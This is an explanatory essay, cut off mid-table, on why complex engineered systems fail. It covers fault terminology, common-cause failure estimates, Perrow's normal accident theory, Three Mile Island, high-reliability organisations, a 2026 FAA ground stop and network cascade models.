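# How complex engineered systems fail, whether natural systems fail differently, and what this means for relying on AI

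## What is a complex engineered system, and what makes it fragile?

A complex engineered system is a large set of interacting parts that people have built for a purpose, and whose overall behaviour nobody can predict by studying each part separately. Examples include power grids, air traffic networks and cloud computing services. The people and organisations that run the equipment are also part of the system, because their decisions affect what it does. Such a system is fragile if a small disturbance, or one that nobody planned for, can make it lose much of its function. Engineers study such failures in nuclear power, offshore oil and computing, and biologists and ecologists ask similar questions about organisms and ecosystems.

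Much of the vocabulary comes from reliability engineering, and several of the terms have looser everyday meanings. A small hospital's power supply can illustrate most of them. The hospital takes its electricity from the public grid and keeps two diesel generators in the basement. When the grid power goes out, an automatic switch should start the generators and connect them within seconds.

### Faults, failures and accidents

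Suppose water has seeped into one generator's fuel tank. This is a fault, a wrong state in one part, and for months it makes no difference. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as an incorrect part of the system's state that could lead to a failure, and a failure as the moment when the service users receive stops being correct. Under these definitions, a fault is dormant until it produces an error. A fault that stays harmless until particular conditions expose it is also called a latent defect.

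One night the grid supply cuts out. The first generator starts, draws in the water and stalls, and the second carries the load alone. The hospital has had a fault and an error but no failure, because the wards stayed lit. If the second generator had also stalled, the supply would have failed, meaning that it would have stopped providing a function it exists to provide. If a patient on a ventilator had then died, the failure would have become an accident, an unintended event that does harm.

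Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on the level of the system being considered. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system with components of its own, down to whatever level the analyst cares about. The mechanic would say the first generator has failed, while the hospital's manager would call the same event a fault within a power supply that still works.

A system can also fail when every part meets its specification. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification described the function badly. If the hospital's designers listed the operating theatres for backup power but forgot the pumps that supply them with water, surgery can stop even though every machine performs as ordered. In a system accident, several faults interact in a way nobody anticipated.

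### Robust to what?

Reliability is the continuity of correct service, which engineers usually express as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. It differs from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic harm to users and surroundings. A generator that starts every time but vents its exhaust into a hospital ward is reliable but dangerous. If the same generator never started, it would be unreliable, but by itself it would be safe.

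Robustness is the ability to keep performing a stated function under a stated set of disturbances, though people often leave out the function and the disturbances. A hospital's power supply may be robust to a two-hour grid outage but fail in a two-week one, when the diesel runs out. It may also keep the lights on through a storm but have a half-second gap in the current, which can shut down the hospital's computers. Calling a power supply, a bridge, an immune system or a piece of software "robust" tells us very little unless we name the function and the disturbance.

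Resilience is the ability to recover or adapt after a function has been lost. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines it more broadly, to also include resisting and absorbing a hazard's effects. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing designs, because a system can resist damage well but recover badly, or the other way round. A hospital with good generators and no plan for losing them is robust but has little resilience, while a field clinic whose staff work by torchlight every week is resilient but not very robust.

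Many systems have degraded modes, in which they keep providing part of their service. With one generator, for example, the hospital keeps its operating theatres and intensive care running but closes the laundry. A fragile system has no degraded mode for the disturbance in question, so even a small one takes it from full service to almost none.

Protection against one disturbance can create exposure to another. The automatic switch protects the hospital against grid outages, but if it sticks, it can cut off power to the wards while the grid is working. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that this pattern is general. In their view, complexity arises in highly evolved organisms and technologies mainly because it provides mechanisms for robustness, and the added complexity can then create new fragility.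 If they are right, a system will normally be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others, so asking whether it is robust or fragile overall is a poor question.

### Complicated and complex

In the *Nature* essay *Engineering complex systems* (2004), the engineer Ottino distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. An elaborate mechanical watch, with about a thousand parts, is complicated. A watchmaker can understand each part in isolation and reassemble the watch. The watch does not adapt, and one key defect may stop it. A complex system adapts and, to some degree, organises itself without a central authority. Taking it apart does not necessarily explain what the whole does. Ottino's examples include ecosystems, the chemical pathways inside a cell, the web and the US power grid.

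The last two are awkward examples because engineers made them. Ottino says that engineers developed the components of such networks but did not plan their connection. That is a little too strong for a power grid, where somebody did plan each line, but the grid as a whole grew without a plan over decades as owners added plants and lines for their own reasons. In the hospital, each generator is complicated, but the generators together with the grid, the fuel suppliers, the maintenance contract and the night staff are closer to complex.

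People build engineered systems for a purpose, while natural systems arise without a designer, but many systems are a mix of the two. Farmers choose their crops and lay out their fields, and foresters decide which trees to plant and when to fell them, but they don't design the biology of the plants, soil and pests. City planners lay out streets but don't plan the city's economy. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is also a mix, because engineers write the training procedure but not the internal settings it produces.

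It helps to ask separately who chose a system's parts, who chose the connections between them, and whose purpose the whole system serves, because the answers can differ. No one chose a wild river's parts or connections, and it serves no designer's purpose. In a dammed river, people designed the dam, the reservoir and the release schedule, but not the rain.

### Why two backups are worth less than they seem

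The hospital's second generator is an example of redundancy, which means having more parts than needed so that a spare can take over. Suppose each generator fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, so the second generator appears to cut the risk a hundredfold.

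But the generators stand in the same basement, burn fuel from the same delivery and rely on the same mechanic. A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts within a short time for one shared reason, and it defeats redundancy. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its handbook for risk analysts. The analyst takes each machine's total chance of failure, Q, and assigns a fraction β of it to causes that disable all the machines at once. The remainder, (1 − β)Q, stays independent. For two machines, to a close approximation:

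chance that both fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both generators fail is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. This is more than ten times the probability calculated by assuming independent failures, and shared causes account for over 90 per cent of the total. Under this model, adding a third identical generator would reduce the probability of all of them failing only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999.

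That last result is too pessimistic, because a shared cause may disable only two of the three machines. The NRC's own plant models use the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities to failures of one machine, two machines or more. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) provides the figures for this model, compiled from the records of American nuclear plants. With its general averages and the same 1-in-100 chance of each generator failing, adding a third generator cuts the chance of losing them all about sixfold, from roughly 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 20,000. If the generators failed independently, adding the third would cut that chance a hundredfold.

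The shared fraction varies greatly with the equipment and with who estimates it. For a redundant pair in a US nuclear plant, Ma and Kvarfordt give an average of about 2 per cent, based on operating experience from 1997 to 2015. That is half the value from the 1991–2005 data. For emergency diesel generators failing to start, the records from 2006 to 2020 contain about 153 independent failures and one common-cause event. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate the shared fraction for a pair of these generators at 0.83 per cent, but with so few events the plausible range is about 0.1 to 2.2 per cent.

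Oil and gas installations look worse. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, together with the people who ran them. It suggested shared fractions of 11 to 20 per cent for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's data handbook. For certain equipment, common-cause failures ranged from none at some installations to a great many at others. The nuclear and petroleum figures are not strictly comparable, since the two teams counted different equipment under different definitions. Still, the petroleum result suggests that designers had been overrating their backups by a factor of about two or more. The table applies several of these fractions to the hospital's 1-in-100 generators.

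| Share of failures with a common cause | Where the share comes from | Both backups fail about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full independence | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 0.83% | Nuclear-plant diesel generators failing to start (Ma and Kvarfordt) | 1 time in 5,500 |
| 2.05% | Average redundant pair in US nuclear plants (Ma and Kvarfordt) | 1 time in 3,300 |
| 5% | Earlier handbook value for oil and gas shutdown valves | 1 time in 1,700 |
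| 10% | The worked example | 1 time in 925 |
| 12% | Shutdown valves, from field data (Hauge and colleagues) | 1 time in 780 |
| 20% | Fire dampers, from field data (Hauge and colleagues) | 1 time in 480 |

One defence is diversity. Zio (2025) distinguishes equipment diversity, such as buying from different manufacturers, from functional diversity, which means relying on different physical principles. The hospital might replace one generator with batteries on the roof, which neither bad diesel nor a flooded basement would affect. But different equipment can still share a weakness. According to the NRC handbook, electric and steam-driven backup water pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant both failed in 1998 because the packing that seals their shafts failed.

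### Rare events that dominate the total

The hospital's planners also need to know how bad a disturbance can get, and the past can mislead them about this. The past is a good guide for some quantities, such as adult height, which closely follows a bell curve. If men in some country average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, about 1 in 44 is taller than 189 centimetres, 1 in 30,000 is taller than 203 and 1 in a billion is taller than 217. (Medical conditions produce a few more very tall men than that.) The odds fall so quickly that a sample of a few hundred men gives a fair idea of the tallest person one will ever meet, and no single man changes the average much.

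Earthquake energies, by contrast, follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Each one-unit step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy but only about a tenth as many earthquakes, so each class releases roughly three times as much energy in total as the class below it. The number of earthquakes that release at least an energy E falls roughly as E to the power of −2/3, up to a limit set by the size of the Earth's faults. Multiplying the energy by a thousand therefore makes such earthquakes only a hundred times rarer.

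Averages from such a distribution can be misleading. A region may have only small earthquakes for thirty years and then release more energy in one minute than in all those years combined, even though the underlying process has not changed. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when event sizes have heavy tails than when they follow a bell curve.

### Hazards and disasters

The United Nations defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN's disaster risk office, defines a hazardous event as a hazard that occurs at a particular place and time. A disaster is a serious disruption of a community that results when hazardous events interact with exposure (the people and assets in the hazard's path), vulnerability and capacity (people's resources for coping). An earthquake in an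 empty desert is not a disaster, because it harms nobody. The river that floods the hospital's street is a hazard, and the decision to put both generators in the basement helps to turn it into a disaster.

The UN scheme allows for mixed cases here too. "Socionatural" hazards combine natural and human causes, for instance through environmental degradation or climate change.

This distinction affects any comparison between engineered and natural systems. A power grid can fail because it has a function, whereas a geological fault has none, so its slipping is not a failure. Organisms are a middle case. Nobody designed the heart, but it does something the body needs and can stop doing it. The death toll from an earthquake depends on buildings, warning and rescue as much as on the Earth. Comparing it with the death toll from industrial accidents as "nature against technology" therefore means comparing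 two sets of human arrangements.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and say that a system should be dependable enough for how much others depend on it. Overreliance is depending on a system more than its actual reliability, or one's ability to do without it, warrants. A hospital that throws out its torches because its generators have always started may be overrelying on the generators, even if they are excellent.

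We don't yet know whether engineered systems are more fragile than natural ones, and the question includes several smaller ones. Why do complex systems fail when no single part is at fault, and how does a local fault spread? Does tuning a system for efficiency make it fragile? Are organisms and ecosystems better protected than machines, or do they only seem so because we mostly see the survivors? How do technological accidents compare with natural hazards in size and frequency? Why do people come to rely too much on what they have designed? Does advanced AI fail like a machine or like something that grew? What happens when many organisations depend on the same few models, and what evidence would justify relying on one?

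## Why do complex systems fail when no single part is to blame?

The best-known answer comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and later extended its argument to other industries. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1984) argues that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however carefully people train the operators and write the procedures, because these accidents result from how the parts affect one another.

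Perrow begins with an everyday example. You have a job interview, but the coffee pot cracks, you lock your car keys inside the house, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and a strike has stopped the buses. Each failure is minor, and each had a backup. Perrow argues that you missed the interview because the failures interacted when there was no slack left, and that no single failure explains it.

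### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop, kept under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while workers were trying to clear a blocked filter, the secondary loop's pumps stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but two valves left closed after maintenance blocked their water.

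With nothing to carry the heat away, pressure in the primary loop rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down. The core still needed cooling because a core goes on producing heat after shutdown. When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant drained out through it. The valve's light on the control panel tracked only the electrical signal sent to the valve. When the light went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. By Perrow's count, four things had gone wrong within 13 seconds.

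Emergency pumps then began forcing water into the primary loop. The operators had no gauge for the water in the core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level rose even as the core lost water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. The NRC estimates that roughly two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

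### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow contrasts system accidents with component failure accidents, in which the damage follows a path the designers had anticipated, as when a wing breaks off and the aircraft crashes. He argues that two properties make a system prone to system accidents.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned or invisible ways. On an assembly line, a stopped machine holds up the next one, and everyone can see it. In a chemical plant, a heat exchanger may cool a reactor and also warm a tank elsewhere, so its failure upsets two processes that operators think of as separate. Indirect instruments, such as the valve light at Three Mile Island, make such interactions harder to see.

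Tight coupling is a lack of slack or time between parts. A university has slack because it can postpone a lecture or find another lecturer. In a reactor, operators can't postpone the heating of the core, the cooling steps have to happen in a fixed order, and the only spare pumps are those already installed.

Perrow thinks people can manage either complexity or tight coupling on its own. If a system is tightly coupled but simple, operators can rehearse the right response, and if it is complex but loosely coupled, they have time to work out what has happened. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators need the freedom to investigate and improvise because the situation is unfamiliar, but they also need to follow a drill set from above because there is no time for discussion. Perrow doubts that an organisation can work both ways.

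He placed industries on a grid according to the two properties. The table gives a selection.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Mostly complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Mining, research firms, universities |

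Perrow admitted that he placed systems by his own judgement, since nobody had a reliable way to measure either property. He put power grids on the linear side, for instance, whereas Ottino used the US grid as a standard example of a complex system.

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they follow from a system's own characteristics, not because they are frequent. Dying is normal in the same sense, although each person does it only once. His theory therefore gives no accident rate, which makes it hard to test.

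In his policy advice, he weighs a technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost without it. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would restrict marine transport and DNA research to keep their benefits at lower risk. He would tolerate chemical plants, airlines, air traffic control, mining and fossil-fuel power stations, with modest improvements.

Putting nuclear power and fossil fuels in those groups looks backwards if one counts expected deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour from European coal, nearly all from air pollution, and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. Perrow argued that people can reasonably mind one catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths. That is fair, but they would have to weigh deaths in a catastrophe several hundred times more heavily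 to reverse the comparison. The nuclear figure is less certain than the coal figure, because a single very bad accident could raise it a lot.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

A recent failure in the United States is a good test of the theory. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to a House subcommittee on 1 December.

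According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), Bedford traced the trouble to a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician for the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre optic line stopped the router from configuring itself. Bedford said in testimony reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) that the technician didn't know about the fault and forced the installation through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with signalling messages.

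The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds would be small for modern equipment, but it destabilised the FAA's old machines. Radar and radio became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and the trouble sometimes affected both their primary and backup lines. The network stabilised only after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

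L3Harris (2026) gave a different explanation the day before the hearing. It said that an incompatibility between two types of router triggered the flood, and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit made the problem worse. The company did not mention a faulty line, a failed first attempt or a forced installation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device had performed exactly as configured, and that HPE did not make the router for which L3Harris had requested a software fix.

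All three accounts could be true. An incompatibility between routers may have been a latent defect that did no harm until someone forced a half-configured device onto a faulty line. The parties disagree mainly about who was responsible, and they have money at stake. The government was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, and L3Harris has a contract to upgrade the network that could be worth $3.5 billion. The bad installation is also only a "preliminary root cause", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

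Reported flight cancellations range from under 10,000 to nearly 20,000, apparently because the reports cover different days. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 9,000 on the Friday, according to 박's *美 항공 이륙 중단 사태 여파 사흘째…누적 결항 1만 7000편 육박* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Air Travel Remains Disrupted Sunday as 2,000 Flights Are Canceled* (2026) adds more than 6,400 for Saturday and 2,000 for Sunday, for a total of about 17,500. That is close to the more than 18,000 disrupted flights reported in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

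The FAA counted fewer cancellations, 12,462. This is probably an early tally, because it nearly matches the 12,500 that *More than 12,500 flights canceled Friday and Saturday* (ABC News, 2026) reported on a page last updated that Saturday morning. The best estimate is therefore 17,500 to 18,000 cancellations over three days. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all the cancellations it counted, and the same presumably applies to the larger figure.

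### Was it a system accident?

If Bedford is right, the ground stop is close to a textbook system accident. Perrow counts any damage that disrupts a system's output as an accident, even if nobody is hurt. Bedford told Congress that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". They had little reason to look for it. Burke reports that the FAA had already converted 3,700 connections from copper to fibre, and that 68 similar devices had caused no problems.

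No one could see what was happening at the time, either. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Two days later, the FAA and L3Harris were still testing routers with help from two equipment makers and the FBI (Kite, 2026, *FAA ground stop*). The backup copper line also fits the theory well, since safety equipment became part of how the accident happened.

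The coupling is less clear-cut. The telecommunications network was tightly coupled, because nothing stopped trouble at remote sites from reaching most of the country's en route centres. Air traffic had more slack, because the system had a degraded mode, though a very expensive one. Officials could keep aircraft on the ground while engineers looked for the cause, and some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026).

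The accident may also have been more foreseeable than Bedford suggested. Hanson notes that in 2009 a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. So the FAA and its contractor already knew that one badly configured router could disrupt traffic widely. A limit on the messages that any one site can send might have contained the flood even if nobody had predicted this particular combination of faults. If the technician in this accident broke an existing rule by forcing the installation, the case will look more like an ordinary component failure in which the component was a person.

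### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts chose to study air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. Perrow's theory implied that such systems should have serious accidents, and the group wanted to know why they had so few.

Their best answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority is that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, as long as its members know when to switch. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, found that these organisations follow ordinary hierarchy and written procedure in quiet periods, but when the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank. For certain emergencies, everyone has a rehearsed role. On a carrier, even a very junior sailor who sees a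 hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, described the habits of mind behind this record. People in such organisations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, practise recovering from surprises and defer to expertise over seniority. The ground stop offers evidence both for and against this school's view. Controllers brought thousands of aircraft down safely with unreliable radar and radio, but an installation had failed three weeks earlier, which was the sort of small warning that a highly reliable organisation is supposed to pursue.

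The main weakness of the research is that the group chose organisations because they were successful. Without accident-prone carriers for comparison, nobody can tell whether the reliability comes from these habits or from large budgets and constant training. The researchers also never claimed that such organisations were free of accidents, so they disagree with Perrow less than it first appears.

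### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

To test both theories, the political scientist Scott Sagan worked out what each would predict about redundancy, discipline and learning, then searched the records of the US nuclear forces (*The Limits of Safety*, 1993). These records seemed likely to support the high-reliability school, because the military had money and strict discipline and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

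He found a long series of near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

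In another case, redundancy itself created a risk. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board and the bomber, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station, the crash could have looked like the enemy attack that the crew was there to confirm or rule out.

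Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. A supporter of the high-reliability school could reply that every one of these incidents was stopped. Near-misses alone can't settle the matter, because they show both that danger arose and that it was contained. How the organisations responded afterwards is better evidence. If the high-reliability school is right, they should have studied their near-misses closely and learned from them, but Sagan often found that they had played down the danger, blamed individuals or fixed only the specific fault.

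### Hopkins's objection

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks Perrow's theory explains very little. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argues that the theory's two main concepts are too vague to rank systems by, and that it applies to only a small class of accidents. Perrow largely concedes the second point. He did not count the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents.

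Hopkins went further in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), denying that the theory fits even its founding case. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water, but they found the leak in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but 18 months later the company still had not sent them out. Hopkins saw this as a failure of management, and argued that better management could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

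Hopkins seems to be right on this point. The decisive step at Three Mile Island was cutting back the emergency water while the relief valve was open, and the engineer had warned about exactly that. A defender of Perrow might answer that the combination of faults was new, since the closed valves on the backup pumps had played no part in Ohio. But the operators opened those valves after eight minutes, and the presidential commission found that the delay had not significantly affected the outcome.

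### Leveson: accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the assumption, which she finds in most accident analysis, that accidents begin with something breaking. She calls safety "a system property, not a component property", in a passage reproduced in the essay *System safety engineering*. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs, sensors and software all worked as specified: the legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors in them registered a touchdown, and the software then shut off the engines some 40 metres above the ground.

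Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst begins with the constraints that must always hold. At the Bhopal plant, for example, water must never touch the stored methyl isocyanate. The analyst then asks who or what enforces each constraint. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a model of the process and updates that model from feedback. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for instance, acted sensibly on the mistaken belief that the valve was shut.

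The same method works before an accident. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst looks for ways a control action could be dangerous: it could be missing when needed, be taken when it does harm, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. The analyst then works out what could cause each one.

In the ground stop, no automatic limit enforced the obvious constraint that no single site should be able to send more traffic than the network can bear. The technician did not know that the line was faulty, so his picture of the process was wrong. The people watching the network were slow to find the source, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, criticised L3Harris for this. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department also faulted the FAA's oversight and asked its own inspector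 general to investigate the contractor. HPE claims that its device operated as configured, which is what Leveson's account would lead one to expect, even though it sounds like an excuse.

This account suggests more remedies than Perrow's does, but after any accident an analyst can name a constraint that nobody enforced. Explaining past accidents is therefore weak evidence that the method works, and its value depends on whether it finds hazards in advance.

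### Cook on latent defects and hindsight

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, makes the related argument that complex systems always contain latent defects, because finding and removing them all would cost too much. The defects change constantly as people repair old equipment and install new. Such systems are therefore always partly broken, and they keep working because they have backups and because people continually make small corrections. A catastrophe happens only when several defects combine, so Cook considers it a mistake to look for a single root cause.

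He also warns that hindsight makes the signs of trouble look obvious and the people involved look careless. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this effect in Cook's own profession by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with every other detail the same. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

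The technician in Arkansas didn't know about the fault in the line when he forced the installation, and L3Harris had moved thousands of sites to fibre largely without interruption. His decision looks more reckless in hindsight than it would have at the time. Hindsight also weakens Hopkins's case somewhat, because any large organisation receives many warnings, and the one that mattered stands out only afterwards. This is less of a problem for his case about Three Mile Island, where the engineer had singled out the problem in writing before the accident.

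Cook may be too generous to the people in charge. Naked Capitalism's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a commentary on his article, objects that he assumes the people responsible for a system want to preserve it and have adequate incentives to do so. That assumption does not fit a company that cuts maintenance to save money, or people who have grown used to a known fault.

### What evidence could decide between these views

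Perrow's theory is hard to refute as he stated it, because an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system counts as normal, while a lack of accidents may only mean that one hasn't happened yet. The high-reliability school has a similar problem, since its proponents can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it fails. A fair test would score systems for complexity and coupling before anyone looked at their accident records, then compare accident rates for the same amount of activity.

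Wolf (2001) found that more complex US oil refineries had more accidental releases. This supports Perrow, though complex refineries may also have more equipment that can leak, which would produce the same result without any surprising interactions.

Aviation provides evidence on the other side. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft became more dependent on software over that period, and Perrow had already put them in his most dangerous quadrant, for complex, tightly coupled systems. The trend shows that people can make such a technology about 40 times safer without simplifying it, though it does not prove that system accidents are avoidable. Perrow partly anticipated this improvement. He expected airlines to keep getting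 safer because they learn quickly from frequent flights and well-investigated crashes.

Analysts could test Leveson's method, STPA, by applying it to a design whose accident history they don't know. She reports one such trial, by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which several teams examined the same nuclear plant system with different methods. Only the team using STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single trial and she invented the method. The inspector general's investigation may help explain the ground stop. If it finds an earlier warning about the routers that nobody acted on, Hopkins's explanation will look better than Perrow's.

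Perrow's distinction between broken parts and unexpected interactions has held up well, and Leveson and Cook both build on a similar one. His claim that safety devices can cause new kinds of failure has also held up well, as Thule and the copper line in Arkansas illustrate. His grid has held up less well because nobody has agreed on how to measure its axes. The claim that serious accidents are inevitable may be true over a long enough period, but someone deciding whether to build or keep a system needs to know whether to expect one in ten years or in ten thousand.

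## How does a local fault become a system-wide failure?

Most faults stay where they start. In a cascading failure, each failed part makes others more likely to fail, so the failure spreads. Researchers have modelled several ways this can happen, but each model leaves out something important.

### Load that moves to the survivors

When a transmission line drops out of a power grid, the electricity it was carrying flows along other lines, some of which may then overload. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes a simplified version of this process, called CASCADE. The model has many identical parts, each with a random starting load. A disturbance adds a little load to every part, and any part that goes over its limit fails. Each failure adds a fixed load to all the other parts, so the surviving parts carry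 more as the cascade continues.

A "failed" line in this model is usually one that protective equipment has disconnected before it could be damaged. Dobson and colleagues point out that such disconnections are routine, while lines hardly ever break. Most of the steps in a large blackout happen because safety devices work as designed.

CASCADE spreads the extra load equally over every surviving part. In a real grid, power follows the physics of the circuit, so the next line to overload may be far from the last one. A map of the lines is therefore a poor guide to which outage will follow which, as *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) indicates. CASCADE also leaves out operators, who might have time to step in during a real cascade.

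### Thresholds and contagion

Failure can also spread without any load moving. A bank that has lent money to other banks may survive one default but not three. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled this kind of spread in 2002, with each part failing once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed.

Suppose a bank fails once one fifth of its partners have failed. A bank with five partners or fewer then fails as soon as any one of them does, while a bank with twenty fails only after four have. Watts called parts that a single partner's failure can bring down "vulnerable", and showed that one fault can spread through much of the network if enough vulnerable parts are linked to one another. With random links and a threshold of one fifth, this is possible when the average number of partners is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network is in small, separate pieces, and above it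 most banks have too many partners for one default to bring them down.

Near the upper end of the range, most faults die out at once because they hit well-connected parts. A rare fault reaches the vulnerable parts and can then bring down nearly everything, including the well-connected parts, which fail once several of their neighbours have. Someone who had watched hundreds of faults die out would have little reason to expect such a collapse.

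In Watts's model, a part fails once a set fraction of its neighbours have failed, so a part with more links can withstand more failures. That is reasonable for a bank that spreads its loans across many borrowers, but it would be wrong for a server that takes over traffic from every neighbour that fails. The model also assumes that no part recovers and nobody intervenes, whereas central banks do intervene.

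### Two networks that need each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, A and B, that depend on each other in this way. The links inside each network are random. Each part of A is paired with one part of B, and each needs the other to work. A part must also be connected to the main body of its own network.

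If some parts of A are removed at random, their partners in B stop working. This cuts other parts of B off from the main body, and those stop too. Their partners in A then fail, and the process repeats until no more parts are cut off. The table shows the result when each part has four links on average, calculated from the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues.

| Share of parts removed | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
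|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

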